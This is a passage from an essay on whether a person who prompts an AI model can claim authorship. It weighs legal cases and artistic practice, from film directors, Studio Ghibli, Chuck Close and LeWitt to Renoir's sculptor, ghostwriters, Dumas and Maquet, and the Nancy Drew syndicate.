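The judges accepted that his contributions were valuable, and that the passages he said he had written could have been protected by copyright on their own. They still ruled that he was not an author of the film. If a substantial creative contribution were enough, they reasoned, the costumer and the hairstylist might qualify too. They looked instead for three things, of which control would often matter most:

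1. Control: the person superintends the work.
2. Shared intent: the people involved have shown outwardly, for instance in a contract or in how they bill themselves, that they mean to be co-authors.
3. Audience appeal: the work's appeal depends on both contributions, and nobody can separate their shares in its success.

Aalmuhammed had no control, because Lee was free to reject anything he suggested. The judges also worried that if they decided otherwise, directors would stop consulting experts for fear of losing sole ownership, and the arts would suffer. The court did let Aalmuhammed continue seeking payment for the value of his work. Lee had signed a "work for hire" agreement with Warner Brothers, under which he wouldn't own the copyright either. Of the five claims in a byline, he could make the one about decisions, but the one about ownership belonged to the studio.

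A person who prompts a model has the power that Lee had, because nothing goes into the published story unless she accepts it. But the judges used that power as a test for choosing between two people who had both contributed, and as far as they could tell from the record, Lee had also "actually formed the picture". The power to reject things doesn't show that a person has formed any of them, since a shopkeeper can reject any item in a warehouse catalogue.

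In *Lindsay v. The Wrecked and Abandoned Vessel R.M.S. Titanic* (1999), the defendants argued before a federal trial court in New York that Alexander Lindsay, a documentary maker, couldn't be the author of footage he hadn't shot. Lindsay said he had directed the filming of the *Titanic*'s wreck during a salvage expedition in 1996. He stayed on a ship at the surface while a submarine took the photographers and their equipment down.

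The judge disagreed because of how much Lindsay said he had done. By his account, he had drawn storyboards specifying camera angles and the order of shots, and had helped design and build the towers that lit the wreck. Every day he briefed the crew in detail on where to put the towers and how to use them, then screened the footage to check that he had the images he wanted. The judge wrote that someone who controls a film so fully that the final product "duplicates his conceptions and visions" may be its author. On this version of events, the chief photographer was only following directions and was not even a joint author.

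The judge ruled at an early stage of the lawsuit, when a court has to assume that the plaintiff's account is true. The ruling shows what could make a director the author of footage that other people shot, but leaves open whether Lindsay did what he claimed. The judge also contrasted him with the plaintiff in an earlier case, *Geshwind v. Garrick*. Geshwind had a contract to produce a 15-second computer animation and hired a graphics company to make it. The court found that few if any of his suggestions had reached the finished piece, and that the company was the author. A person who sends a model a short brief and a couple of comments looks much more like Geshwind than like Lindsay.

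### When other people draw nearly every frame

The director of an animated film can't even rely on actors and a landscape to supply what the script leaves out, because somebody has to draw everything. In traditional hand-drawn animation the work passes through four main stages before the colouring and the final photography:

1. Storyboard. Someone, often the director, sketches the film shot by shot in small panels, with notes on the action, the dialogue and how long each shot lasts.
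2. Layout. An artist draws each shot at full size and fixes the perspective, the background and the positions of the characters.
3. Key drawings. Senior animators draw the poses that define each movement, such as a hand before, during and after it picks up a cup. An animation director then corrects their drawings so that the characters look the same from one shot to the next.
4. In-between drawings. Other animators make the drawings that connect one key pose to the next.

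At each successive stage, the artists have less freedom and the amount of drawing increases. A layout artist working from a small panel still has a lot to invent, whereas an in-between artist has to draw the step between two existing drawings. Film runs at 24 frames a second, and animators often hold each drawing for two or three frames. Even at eight drawings a second, a 90-minute film with a single figure constantly moving would need 43,200 drawings.

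In the *Malcolm X* case the judges remarked in passing that the animators and composers of a Disney film like *The Jungle Book* might perhaps be its authors. The case did not involve an animated film, and the judges gave no further reasons. Audiences often take a different view. The director's job can also vary, as shown by the two directors who founded the Japanese company Studio Ghibli with the producer Toshio Suzuki.

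Isao Takahata studied French literature, never worked as an animator and relied on other people to draw his films, but he directed them in great detail. For *Only Yesterday* (1991) he recorded the voices of the adult leads before the animation began, so that the animators could match the actors' expressions, down to the smile lines around their mouths. For *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya* (2013) he wanted finished images that kept the energy of a quick sketch, and the artists, led by the animator Osamu Tanabe, had to work out how to make a feature film that way. The film took about eight years to make.

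Hayao Miyazaki started out as an in-between artist and never stopped drawing. He draws his own storyboards and corrects or redraws other animators' work. The usual estimate is that he retouched or redrew about 80,000 of the roughly 144,000 drawings in *Princess Mononoke* (1997). Spread over two years without a day off, that is about 110 drawings a day, so he can't have redrawn very many of them from scratch.

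Takahata had earlier directed the television series *Heidi, Girl of the Alps* (1974), for which Miyazaki drew the layouts. A director can thus rely on someone else to compose nearly every shot, even someone with the talent to direct a film himself.

Critics treat *Grave of the Fireflies* (1988) as Takahata's film as readily as they treat *Princess Mononoke* as Miyazaki's. Whether a director draws seems to make little difference to the claim that he made the creative decisions, but it does affect his claim to skill. Someone who admires the line of a sleeve in *Princess Mononoke* may well be admiring Miyazaki's own drawing, whereas the brushwork in *Kaguya* is the achievement of Tanabe and his colleagues, and the film's credits name them.

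### From the director to the prompter

The strongest argument for crediting a person who prompts a model compares her with film directors. Blåhed didn't know how to work the camera, Lindsay stayed on the surface while others filmed the wreck, and Takahata left the drawing to others. People credit them with their films because of what they decided and what they would accept. A person who instructs a model also makes decisions and chooses what to accept, so having the model produce the work shouldn't count against her any more than having others draw counts against Takahata.

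These directors are a good counterexample to the view that authors must produce the words or images themselves. They earned their credit by controlling the details, not by leaving the equipment to others, since the producer of *Casino Royale* didn't operate a camera either. The writer with her 200-word brief had much less control over the details than any of these directors.

Most of these directors also wrote much of what they directed. Blåhed wrote his own script, and Takahata wrote the screenplay of *Grave of the Fireflies*. A feature screenplay often runs to about 20,000 words, and the film-makers usually add storyboards or a shot breakdown before shooting. In animation, the writer's brief would come before the storyboard. She handed it over and got back the equivalent of a finished film without having seen a panel, a layout or a key drawing.

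As a result, she had no chance to correct anything along the way. Her 40 drafts differ from 40 takes of a shot because a director who asks for another take normally says what was wrong with the last one, while the model got the same brief each time. A director also chooses takes separately for every shot, hundreds of times in a film, whereas she chose once, for the whole story. If the best opening was in draft 12 and the best ending in draft 31, she had to do without one of them or rewrite it.

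Directors also differ from AI users in having a crew, although it isn't obvious whose claim to authorship this strengthens. Crew members work out what a film is trying to do and act on it, as Martin did with the books. They also push back, as Aalmuhammed did with revisions meant mostly to make the scenes of conversion and pilgrimage religiously and historically accurate. A capable language model given the script of *Sebastian* might well notice the books too, and models can raise objections, but the user generally has to ask for them. A model will usually carry out a dull idea without objecting.

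Removing a collaborator doesn't enlarge the director's own contribution. If a machine had made Mimmo's contribution to scene 33, Blåhed's part in the scene would have been the same size. The same reasoning answers a defender of the prompter who says that she is in a better position than Blåhed. He may have to share the credit with Mimmo, while she has nobody to share it with if the model has no stake in the work and can't be a co-author, but that doesn't mean she contributed more.

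Films also have credits that list who did each job, so nobody takes Blåhed's name on the poster for *Raptures* as a claim that he did the lighting. A short story with one name under the title has no such list, so its readers will probably assume that the person named wrote the sentences.

The comparison with a director is much stronger if the person works harder. Suppose the writer starts with her own outline, has the model expand it scene by scene, and reads each version before going further. She tells it that the sister wouldn't forgive so quickly, that the kitchen dialogue is too polite, and that the last page should stay in the garden. After four months and 600 rounds of correction, she has put back the stages that the single brief skipped. Jason Allen made a similar argument in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, his suit against the US Copyright Office, about an image that he said had taken him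 at least 624 prompts.

The number of rounds matters less than whether the corrections work. Lindsay's claim depended on footage that matched what he had in mind, and he checked it every evening. If the writer asks for a colder sister and gets one, she is directing in much the same sense as he was, but if she keeps asking until something she likes happens to turn up, she is closer to Apelles and his sponge. Most long sessions with a model, like most shoots, probably contain some of both. Blåhed hadn't planned the focus pull that Elina offered him, but he recognised that it was right when he saw it, and nobody would cut it from his film because it was unplanned.

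After four months of this, the writer could fairly claim to have made the story's creative decisions but not to have written its sentences, much as Takahata could claim the creative decisions in his films but not the brushwork in *Kaguya*.

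## Artists whose works are made by others

Professional printers at Brand X, a New York workshop, printed Chuck Close's *Self-Portrait* (1995) for him. The screenprint is more than five feet tall, and its small squares form the face of a bearded man in glasses. Close had taken the image from one of his own paintings, so the printers, unlike the animators who drew *Kaguya*, had an existing picture to work from.

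Screenprinters push ink through a stencil on a mesh, usually one colour at a time, and each colour has to land in exactly the right place. Colgate University Museums' catalogue entry for *Self-Portrait* lists 80 colours and an edition of 50. If each colour took one pass per sheet, the printers made 4,000 passes, not counting proofs and spoiled sheets.

Mag Uidhir holds that an author is directly responsible for a work's being the kind of work it is, but he still considers Close the sole author of the print. Close alone chose the image, colour system, scale, medium, printing surface and number of copies. The printers helped him work out a process for making such a print, then carried it out.

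The printers had intentions of their own as they worked, but for Mag Uidhir those were a proxy for Close's, as the students' were for Lichtenstein's. A printer lining up the 31st colour with the 30th wants the edges to meet only because Close's print requires it. If Close had wanted a blurred face, the printer would have tried just as carefully to misalign the edges.

The division isn't always this clear. Somebody has to decide whether each mixed ink is near enough to the colour in the painting, and if Close didn't check all 80, a printer decided some of them. Mag Uidhir could answer that the printer was trying to match Close's colour, not to choose a better one. Museums avoid the problem by listing the jobs separately, as film credits do. The Whitney Museum's entry for *Self-Portrait* lists Close as the artist, Brand X as the printer and Pace Editions as the publisher.

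Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings, and his assistants, gallery staff or untrained volunteers often did the drawing. In one set of instructions from 1971, he specified lines in four colours, neither short nor straight, drawn at random until they cover the whole wall. Mag Uidhir says that anyone who properly carries out LeWitt's *Plan for Wall Drawing* (1969) has made a LeWitt, and that LeWitt is its only author, because nobody becomes an author merely by following instructions. LeWitt, however, called the artist and the draftsman collaborators in a 1971 statement, observing that each person draws a line differently.

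LeWitt's instructions for the coloured lines are far shorter than the 200-word brief for the invented story. If he is the author of a wall drawing made entirely by other people, the shortness of the writer's brief alone can't rule out her claim to authorship.

### The client who orders a picture

Most people who describe a picture for someone else to make get no credit for it. A couple might ask an illustrator to paint their dog at the helm of a fishing boat, in a yellow raincoat, with a storm coming. They look at a sketch, ask her to make the dog look braver, and pay her. If they told a guest that they were the artists, the guest would think they had painted the picture, and would feel misled to learn about the illustrator. The most common objection to crediting people who prompt generative models is that they are clients like this couple, with the model in the illustrator's place.

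Close and the couple both had someone else make a picture to their wishes, so the objection depends on how their cases differ. One difference is detail, because a finished painting specifies nearly everything that a sentence about a dog leaves open. But detail can't be the whole explanation, since many clients give more of it than LeWitt did. It matters more whether the instructions specify what people will value in the work. Few people look at a LeWitt wall drawing to admire the curve of one particular line, but the dog's expression accounts for much of the value of the couple's picture.

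Close also knew the medium. Kathan Brown, a master printer who made a mezzotint with him in 1972 that many had thought impossible, said that their successes came from trying to satisfy his needs. Someone who understands printing can ask for things that are feasible and can tell what went wrong when a print fails. This knowledge helps, but a person can do without some of it, as Blåhed did with the camera on *Raptures*.

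Both Close and the couple could send work back. Print artists often ask to see several proofs before they approve an edition, and the couple asked for the dog to look braver. But Close could compare a proof with his painting and point to the square that was wrong. The couple had nothing to compare the sketch with, so they could only say whether they liked it.

Convention also separates them. People who buy prints generally know that artists use printers, so Close's signature doesn't mislead them, and nobody expects a client to sign an illustration. But a convention only affects how people read a name. It doesn't change how much each person decided, and it can be unfair to the people whose names it leaves out, several of whom have gone to court.

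### A sculpture on a steam grate

In 1985 the Community for Creative Non-Violence, a Washington group that campaigned for homeless people, wanted a sculpture for a Christmas pageant. Its members conceived a modern Nativity scene, with a life-sized homeless black family huddled on a steam grate in place of the Holy Family. They also chose the title, *Third World America*, and an inscription saying that there was still no room at the inn. James Earl Reid, a Baltimore sculptor, agreed to make the figures and charge only for costs, up to $15,000.

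The group kept making suggestions as Reid worked. One of its leaders, Mitch Snyder, took him to see people living on the streets and pointed out that they tended to lie on the grates. After that, Reid sketched only reclining figures. Reid wanted to put the family's belongings in suitcases or shopping bags, but the group insisted on a shopping cart. Its members also built the base with the grate. Afterwards both sides claimed the copyright.

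In the United States an employer counts as the author of what its employees make as part of their jobs. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a group that had commissioned a sculpture argued that it had controlled the sculptor, Reid, closely enough to be his employer for this purpose. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Reid was skilled, used his own tools in his own studio, chose his own hours and worked for the group for less than two months. The justices accepted that the group had directed enough of the work to get a sculpture that met its specifications, but said this control did not settle whether he was an employee. As a general rule, they wrote, the author is the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression.

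The Supreme Court left open whether the group and Reid were joint authors. The appeals court had already suggested that they might be and had sent the question back to the trial judge, but the two sides settled before the judge answered it. The group kept the sculpture and accepted Reid as its author. The case therefore supports the client objection up to a point, since conceiving the work, specifying it and vetoing parts of it didn't make the group the sole author.

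### Renoir's hands

In 1913 Pierre-Auguste Renoir was in his seventies and had such severe arthritis that he could paint only with the brushes tied to his hands. His dealer, Ambroise Vollard, wanted him to try sculpture. According to *Ricard Guinó, bones mans i bons advocats* (Barbarà, 2022), Vollard told Renoir that he would find him the hands if Renoir had the ideas. The sculptor Aristide Maillol turned the job down and recommended his young assistant, Richard Guino. By 1918 Renoir and Guino had produced about thirty sculptures, which were released under Renoir's name.

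Guino's side took Renoir's heirs to court in 1965. Both families accepted that Guino had shaped the works, but they disagreed about how closely Renoir had supervised him. The Guinos said that Renoir handed over a sketch with some precise instructions, then painted on the ground floor while Guino worked alone in the basement or the garden. The Renoirs said that Renoir followed the work from his wheelchair and pointed out corrections with a stick. Time's *Property Rights*, published during the case, supported the Renoirs' account and described "strict and detailed supervision". The chief judge gave the art dealer Alfred Daber up to six months to study whether the sculptures bore Guino's "personal stamp, even a modest one".

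A Paris court recognised Guino as co-author in 1971, and France's highest civil court confirmed this in November 1973, eight months after his death. His heirs gained half of the future income from the sculptures, and museums had to change their labels to "Renoir/Guino". French lawyers usually summarise the reasoning as a finding that Renoir had accepted some of the poses and expressions without dictating them.

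That distinction makes it harder for someone who prompts a model to claim authorship. The writer of the 10,000-word story accepted 9,500 words and dictated very few of them. If a human assistant had written those words from her brief, a French court that followed the Renoir ruling would have good reason to recognize the assistant as at least a co-author.

The result also depended on what the Guinos asked for. Barbarà thinks their lawyers were shrewd to claim co-authorship instead of trying to displace Renoir, because Renoir's name was worth a great deal and they wanted Guino's name beside it. By contrast, the Catalan craftsman Pere Casanovas has made well-known sculptures for Antoni Tàpies, Jaume Plensa and others but has never claimed co-authorship. He says he is often a creator but never stops being a craftsman.

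Daverat's *Droit de la propriété littéraire et artistique* describes a 2017 French case in which a sculptor claimed to be co-author of a bronze he had made from a painter's gouache, with the painter's consent. He argued that he had chosen the form and the materials, but his claim failed because he couldn't prove that he had contributed anything of his own.

### The pope, the meteorite and the missing defendant

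Daniel Druet made wax figures of celebrities for the Musée Grévin in Paris. Between 1999 and 2006 he also made eight figures, or nine by some counts, for the Italian artist Maurizio Cattelan. They include the pope knocked down by a meteorite in *La Nona Ora* (1999) and the kneeling, boy-sized Hitler in *Him* (2001). France-Amérique's *Druet v. Cattelan* says that the instructions came by fax in broken French, that the two men had no contract, and that Druet earned between 10,000 and 30,000 euros for each work.

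Druet asked a Paris court to declare him the sole author of the figures. He sued the Perrotin gallery, which represents Cattelan, the publisher Turenne Éditions and the Monnaie de Paris, a museum that had shown the works, but not Cattelan himself. Like the Berne Convention, French law presumes that the person named on a work is its author. The Art Newspaper France (2022) reported that in July 2022 the judges declared Druet's claims inadmissible because he couldn't overturn that presumption without making Cattelan a party to the case.

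Noce (2022), in *Paris court rejects wax sculptor’s claim he is the true creator*, reports that Druet claimed to have received only "vague indications", and that the judges replied that Cattelan's instructions were precise, sometimes down to the millimetre, and that Cattelan alone had prescribed the staging. Finestre sull'Arte's *Cattelan also wins case on appeal against sculptor who made his works* quotes the judges on the direction of the figures' gaze, the lighting and the destruction of a glass roof. An appeal court upheld the decision in June 2024.

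Perrotin overstated the 2022 ruling by celebrating it as a landmark that enshrined conceptual art. According to the summary of a legal commentary in Jurisquare's *Volume 2023 : 1* (2023), Druet was excluded on purely procedural grounds, though the commentator doubts that he would have won sole authorship on the merits. USA Art News' *Maurizio Cattelan Narrowly Wins a Legal Case Against His Disgruntled Fabricator* quotes Druet's lawyer, Jean-Baptiste Bourgeois, as insisting that his client never claimed the staging, only the wax models. If so, the judges' remarks about gaze, lighting and glass don't address his claim.

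Mag Uidhir's question, "author of it as what?", helps here. Cattelan is plainly an author of *La Nona Ora* as an installation, since the fallen pope, the stone and the broken glass were his idea. Druet could be an author of the pope as a wax portrait, but only if the faxes let him decide how the portrait would look. If they specified it to the millimetre, he was closer to a Brand X printer. Neither court had to decide which was the case.

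An earlier French ruling was based on what buyers believed about who had made a work. The artist Daniel Spoerri was known for fixing the remains of meals to boards and hanging them on the wall. Daverat describes one that an eleven-year-old had made. Spoerri authenticated it by writing on the back that it was "made under licence", and an auction catalogue offered it as his own work. In 2005 France's highest civil court held that, in a public auction, the actual author of a work is the person who personally makes it, and that the text on the back hadn't properly informed the buyer.

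LeWitt's wall drawings would fare badly under that rule, and Daverat notes that the law here differed greatly from the art world's way of attributing works. The ruling concerns authenticity at auction, not copyright, and doesn't decide who deserves artistic credit. But the buyer's complaint seems fair.

### Ideas and small decisions

The novelist Neal Stephenson argues that having ideas is not making art, because a work of art is the product of a great many "microdecisions", such as where a painter puts each stroke or which word a novelist uses next. An audience that spends time with the work responds to those decisions. On this view, someone who only has the idea and leaves the small decisions to a machine has skipped most of what makes the work art.

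This fits Close well enough, since he had already made his small decisions when he painted the picture. It can also fit a furniture maker who commented on Stephenson's essay. This person designs the pieces in detail, has computer-controlled machines cut the parts, and is hesitant about being called an artist. The furniture maker can leave all the cutting to machines because few decisions remain after the design stage.

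Another commenter, who trained in the visual arts, objected that the gallery world calls people artists if they commission works and put their names on them, especially since Andy Warhol. This is largely accurate about how galleries use the word, but it doesn't show that they are right to use it that way. Collectors who pay for a famous name may not care much who made the decisions.

LeWitt offers a better reply. In 1967 he wrote of conceptual art that "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art", meaning that the artist makes all the plans and decisions beforehand and the execution is perfunctory. On this view Stephenson is wrong about a whole class of works, because their audiences are supposed to attend to the idea rather than judge the brushwork.

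But LeWitt's reply applies only where the execution really is perfunctory, so it helps few people who prompt. The model was still making decisions about the writer's characters several thousand words after it had used everything in her brief. Readers of a short story care about those decisions, and about the sentences, more than visitors to a LeWitt wall need to care about each line. Stephenson's view is too narrow for conceptual art but seems about right for most fiction.

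### Between Close and the client

The writer is much more like the couple with the dog than like Close. Like them, she had no finished version to compare the drafts with, so she could only say which one she liked. Picking from 40 drafts adds something, but a client who chooses among an illustrator's sketches does much the same on a smaller scale. The group that commissioned *Third World America* probably decided more about its sculpture than she did about her story. It chose the subject, the figures, the setting and the cart, and it built the base, but it did not get the credit for the figures.

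She did more than the couple by rewriting the 500 words, since a client doesn't usually do any of the painting. In those passages she made both the large decisions and the small ones, as Close did when he painted his portrait.

The client objection has a weakness, however. People refuse to call the couple artists partly because the illustrator has a better claim, but if the model can't be an author, the writer has no such rival. It doesn't follow that she authored the other 9,500 words, but they may have no author at all.

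Her method would be closer to Close's if she wrote a complete draft first and asked the model to turn it into verse. She could then compare the result with her draft and point to the line that had gone wrong. Or she could follow LeWitt and publish her brief with all 40 drafts, so that readers could see what one instruction produces. The individual sentences would then hardly matter, and she would have a strong claim to be the sole author of the whole, as a conceptual piece, even though she had written none of the stories in it.

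## Ghostwritten books

A ghostwriter is paid to write under another person's name. Publishers usually give readers one finished text with one name on it, even when a ghostwriter wrote it, and hardly any writer publishes the brief along with the book. Ghostwriting looks closer to the invented story than film or printmaking does, since in both cases someone supplies instructions and gets back prose.

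Ghostwriting goes back at least to ancient Greece, where logographers wrote speeches for other people. In *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?*, Anderson (2026) traces the word to a 1908 newspaper article from Lincoln, Nebraska, about an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 by helping a society woman with a book.

### From contract to acknowledgement

A ghostwriting job starts with a contract. The client pays a fee and will own the text, and the ghostwriter signs a "warranty of originality", which promises that the ghostwriter has checked the facts and plagiarised nothing. At the top of the market the fee can reach the middle six figures. Contracts used to demand secrecy much more often than they do now, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Is Ghostwriting Ethical?*

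For non-fiction, the ghostwriter interviews the client, takes detailed notes, and regularly checks that the drafts match the client's voice and meaning. Kate Shoup, who has written more than 50 books that don't carry her name, says she may have to use a chief executive's vocabulary instead of her own. The client asks for changes and approves the final text. The ghostwriter's name may appear in the acknowledgements as a "friend" or "consultant", and occasionally on the cover.

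J. R. Moehringer, an American journalist and memoirist, has described two of his ghostwriting jobs in unusual detail. In 2006, while preparing for his last U.S. Open, the tennis player Andre Agassi read Moehringer's memoir about growing up in a neighbourhood bar and called him. The Week reports that they recorded 250 hours of interviews, in which Agassi revealed that he had hated tennis since childhood. At about 150 words a minute, the recordings would contain more than two million words.

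Agassi and Moehringer then revised Agassi's book, *Open* (2009). "He made countless fixes, and I made fixes to his fixes," Moehringer wrote, as quoted by the philosopher Kathleen Stock in UnHerd. He called the resulting voice a hybrid, "though it's all Andre". Agassi offered to share the credit on the cover, The Christian Science Monitor reported, but Moehringer declined. When Moehringer later watched an interviewer praise Agassi for the writing, he found himself shouting at the television to say his own name.

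Prince Harry and his ghostwriter, J. R. Moehringer, worked on *Spare* (2023) for two years through long Zoom calls, text messages and visits, according to the Evening Times' *Prince Harry ghostwriter recounts story creating Spare*. Moehringer cared about scenes and storytelling, while Harry hoped to rebut every lie published about him. Guy, in *Prince Harry's 'Spare' ghostwriter reveals the process behind record-breaking memoir*, describes a row over a retort Harry had made when fellow soldiers mentioned his dead mother during a training exercise. Harry wanted it in the book because people had always doubted his intelligence. Moehringer argued against it until he feared he had gone too far, and then Harry grinned and said he enjoyed getting him worked up.

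Moehringer's own judgment shaped these books, so it is hard to treat his intentions as a mere proxy for his client's. A printer matching Chuck Close's colours, by contrast, doesn't argue with him about what the portrait is for. In his acknowledgements, Prince Harry generously calls Moehringer a "collaborator and friend, confessor and sometime sparring partner", but doesn't say that Moehringer wrote the book. Moehringer made that plain himself in *The New Yorker*. In The Millions' *Prince Harry's Ghostwriter Broke the Rules*, another ghostwriter complained that Moehringer had broken the cardinal rule of the job, never to make the client look bad.

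### A life, some ideas, an outline

A ghostwritten memoir contains something that only the credited person could give. Agassi was the only possible source for the 250 hours of interviews, though another good writer could have replaced Moehringer. The memoir's readers want to know what happened to Agassi and what he thinks about it. *Millie Bobby Brown's debut novel is a bestseller*, in The Conversation, points out that the ghostwriter of a life story doesn't necessarily have to present the client as a competent, imaginative writer.

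Stock is less comfortable with the arrangement. She thinks people read autobiographies partly for the fantasy of direct access to someone's mind, and that a ghostwriter gets in the way. The sentences in *Spare* remind her of Hemingway, Moehringer's literary hero, and she doesn't believe that Harry came up with its musings on childhood and the "core self". She is guessing from the style, and a person can sincerely adopt a thought that someone else put into words for him. But if she is right, Moehringer supplied some of the thoughts presented as Harry's, as well as the prose.

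A business book's author is supposed to supply the ideas. Erik Deckers, who has ghostwritten 11 non-fiction books, defends the practice because some people have something to say but lack the skill to write it. That seems reasonable if a manager spent twenty years learning how to run a warehouse and then paid someone to explain it. But if the ghostwriter also supplies the expertise, readers trust the advice because of experience the manager doesn't have. The same problem arises in popular science. Readers of the physician David Agus presumably thought they were learning medicine from a doctor, but when people found many instances of plagiarism in his books, he held his ghostwriter responsible.

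The client may contribute very little to a ghostwritten novel. *Nineteen Steps* (2023) has only the actor Millie Bobby Brown's name on the cover. It draws on a disaster her grandmother survived, in which 173 people died on the stairs of Bethnal Green tube station in London in 1943. Kathleen McGurl, who had published 14 novels, explained in a blog post how she wrote it. Brown and her family sent research and "plenty of ideas", and there were a couple of Zoom calls. McGurl then wrote the first draft while Brown sent more ideas by WhatsApp, and the book went through several further drafts.

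Brown hadn't kept this secret. The Bookseller's *HQ acquires debut novel by Stranger Things actress Millie Bobby Brown* reported before publication that she had worked on the book with McGurl. Publishers Weekly's review of *Nineteen Steps* credited the book to Brown "with Kathleen McGun", misspelling McGurl's surname. Brown thanked McGurl in the acknowledgements and posted a photograph of the two of them on Instagram. Many readers were still angry. Most people who buy a novel don't read the trade press, and they see the cover before the acknowledgements.

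Some of the anger was about fame. The novelist Claire G. Coleman complained that the book would outsell those by "real authors" because Brown's name was on it. But The Conversation also argues that a person who signs a novel claims an act of skill, imagination and perseverance, an objection that would apply even to someone unknown. Agassi's life didn't depend on his writing well, but writing is most of what a novelist does.

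### Dumas and the man who wrote first

Alexandre Dumas worked the other way round from Brown. His collaborator Auguste Maquet, a history teacher who had struggled to get published, wrote the first drafts, and Dumas wrote the final text. Mombert (2022), in *Dans les archives d'un atelier littéraire*, compares the published version of *The Three Musketeers* (1844) with 101 surviving pages of Maquet's draft, which cover the last part of the novel.

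Dumas and Maquet first agreed on an idea. Maquet read the historical sources and drafted the equivalent of a few chapters, which Dumas rewrote for the newspaper that was serialising the novel. Maquet then waited for the instalment to appear before drafting more.

Dumas kept the outline of Maquet's plot and some of his phrases, and he copied a summary of the siege of La Rochelle almost word for word. But he thoroughly rewrote the action and the dialogue. In Maquet's draft, Cardinal Richelieu gives the spy Milady a string of explicit orders and they quickly strike a bargain. Dumas turned this into five pages in which two clever people arrange murders without openly mentioning them. He also had Richelieu give Milady a signed pass excusing whatever its bearer has done, which d'Artagnan later uses to escape punishment for her death. About a hundred small manuscript pages became two hundred pages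 of a modern edition. Mombert describes the draft as a solid skeleton with almost no style, and thinks this reflects how the men divided the work, not a lack of ability in Maquet.

In 1845 the pamphleteer Eugène de Mirecourt accused Dumas of running a novel factory and listed his books' "true authors". Dumas took him to court, and Mirecourt got 15 days in prison. *Alexandre Dumas et Auguste Maquet* (Schopp, 2025) reprints a letter that Maquet wrote to Dumas after the attack. Maquet gave up all his rights in eight works, including *The Three Musketeers* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, because Dumas had already paid him, and said he was honoured to be Dumas's collaborator. Thirteen years later he asked a court to declare him co-author of eighteen novels, with half the royalties and his name beside Dumas's. He lost in February 1858.

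Dumas boasted that he had collaborators as Napoleon had generals. He also admitted to lending his name to books he hadn't read. One was *Le Chasseur de sauvagine* by Gaspard de Cherville. Dumas said he had contributed the dot on the "i" in the last word of its title.

The same byline therefore covered both a novel that Dumas had largely rewritten and one that he had barely touched. The writer of the invented story did more than make trivial corrections, but her 500 words are far less than Dumas contributed when he rewrote Maquet's pages. If she rewrote nearly every scene of a model's draft and added turns of plot, as he did with Maquet's, she could claim both the skill and the creative decisions in the result. Her readers would have little to complain about, even if the model had written the entire first draft.

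### Carolyn Keene

The Stratemeyer Syndicate, an American company that created children's series, produced the Nancy Drew mysteries under an invented name, Carolyn Keene. Typically one person wrote an outline, another turned it into a book, and often a third edited it. For a Nancy Drew book, the writer got $125, gave up all rights and promised to keep their role secret.

Mildred Wirt Benson began the Nancy Drew series and contributed to 23 of its first 30 books, giving Nancy her adventurous character. When the Stratemeyer Syndicate cut her fee during the Depression, Benson refused to go on, and Walter Karig took over for a while under the same name on the cover. The public first learned that the Syndicate existed from a lawsuit that followed a quarrel with its publisher in the late 1970s.

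Readers could expect each "Carolyn Keene" book to be much like the last, and the pen names on Coral Hart's AI-written romances set a similar expectation. Few people seem to feel cheated by such names, perhaps because no real person is taking credit.

The Syndicate's history is also a rough test of how people divide credit between an outline and the prose. Edward Stratemeyer, who founded it, was roughly in the position of the writer with her 200-word brief, and Benson did what the model does in the invented story. Once the facts came out, people who cared about Nancy Drew mostly celebrated Benson as the woman behind Carolyn Keene, while Stratemeyer's outlines earned him a reputation as a shrewd businessman.

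### Is there a double standard?

The Mikkelsen twins, two entrepreneurs, teach people to make money from books that somebody else writes. *Use of AI in Ghostwriting* (2025), a case study from Virginia Tech, says that their method first relied on human ghostwriters who earned less than a living wage, and has increasingly used AI. The study asks whether it is more acceptable to claim a ghostwriter's work as one's own or an AI system's. Some people think there is no difference, and argue like this:

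1. Readers accept books that a ghostwriter wrote and someone else signed.
2. Signing a book that a generative model wrote is no different in any respect that matters.
3. So readers should accept signed books that a model wrote.

Gareth Price, a technology executive, defends a version of this argument in *Authorship Has Outgrown Its Vocabulary*. Price observes that everyone in publishing knows how books like *Open* are written and that no one calls Agassi a fraud. Price says the named author has never had to produce the text but has to stand behind its claims. A note at the end of the essay discloses that Price used several AI models to draft and revise it.

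The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because the first premise is about what readers accept, not what they should accept. The readers who accepted Carolyn Keene, for example, believed that she existed. The first premise would have to be that readers are right to accept ghostwritten books. Someone who is sure that it is wrong to sign a model's novel can also agree that there is no relevant difference, and conclude that Brown shouldn't have signed hers alone either.

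#### Do readers accept ghostwriting?

Many people don't accept ghostwriting. One social media post told Brown that she should be ashamed and that McGurl's name belonged on the cover. The YouTuber Zoe Sugg's first novel sold nearly 80,000 copies in a week in 2014, and news that an established children's author had written it caused an immediate scandal. Some clients are uneasy too. Whoopi Goldberg admitted in her ghostwritten book that she had meant to write it herself.

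This evidence is a weak guide to public opinion, because people who don't mind ghostwriting have no reason to post about it. *Nineteen Steps* was a bestseller, the row about it soon died down, and Sugg later published more novels with her co-authors' names on the covers. The New European's *Millie Bobby Brown is haunted by her own ghostwriter* mocked the outrage as self-righteous. Other defenders pointed out that celebrities put their names on perfumes they didn't mix.

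Acceptance of ghostwriting seems to vary with the kind of book. *Who Wrote It?* (van Elsas, 2025), a Leiden University student thesis comparing ghostwriting, AI and fan fiction, finds some stigma attached to all three and suggests that authorship may depend on the genre and the author's standing. A convention of using ghostwriters can make a signature honest only if readers know about it. People who buy a tennis player's memoir can guess that he had help, and people who buy a James Patterson thriller can often see his collaborator's name on the cover, but people who buy a ghostwritten debut novel have no such sign.

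The first premise is therefore plausible for memoirs and for books that name the helper, but doubtful at best for a novel with only one name on it.

#### Is using a model any different?

A ghostwriter agrees to the arrangement, gets paid and can refuse, as Benson did when the fee fell. A model can do none of this. But consent and the fee mainly protect the ghostwriter, and a model doesn't need that protection if it has no interests that anyone could harm. In that case, their absence wouldn't necessarily make AI-written books worse.

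A defender of AI has a good reply here, which is that hiding a model may wrong only the readers. Hiding a human writer can also wrong that writer, who sees someone else praised for the work. On this point, the woman who signs a model's story is less at fault than Dumas.

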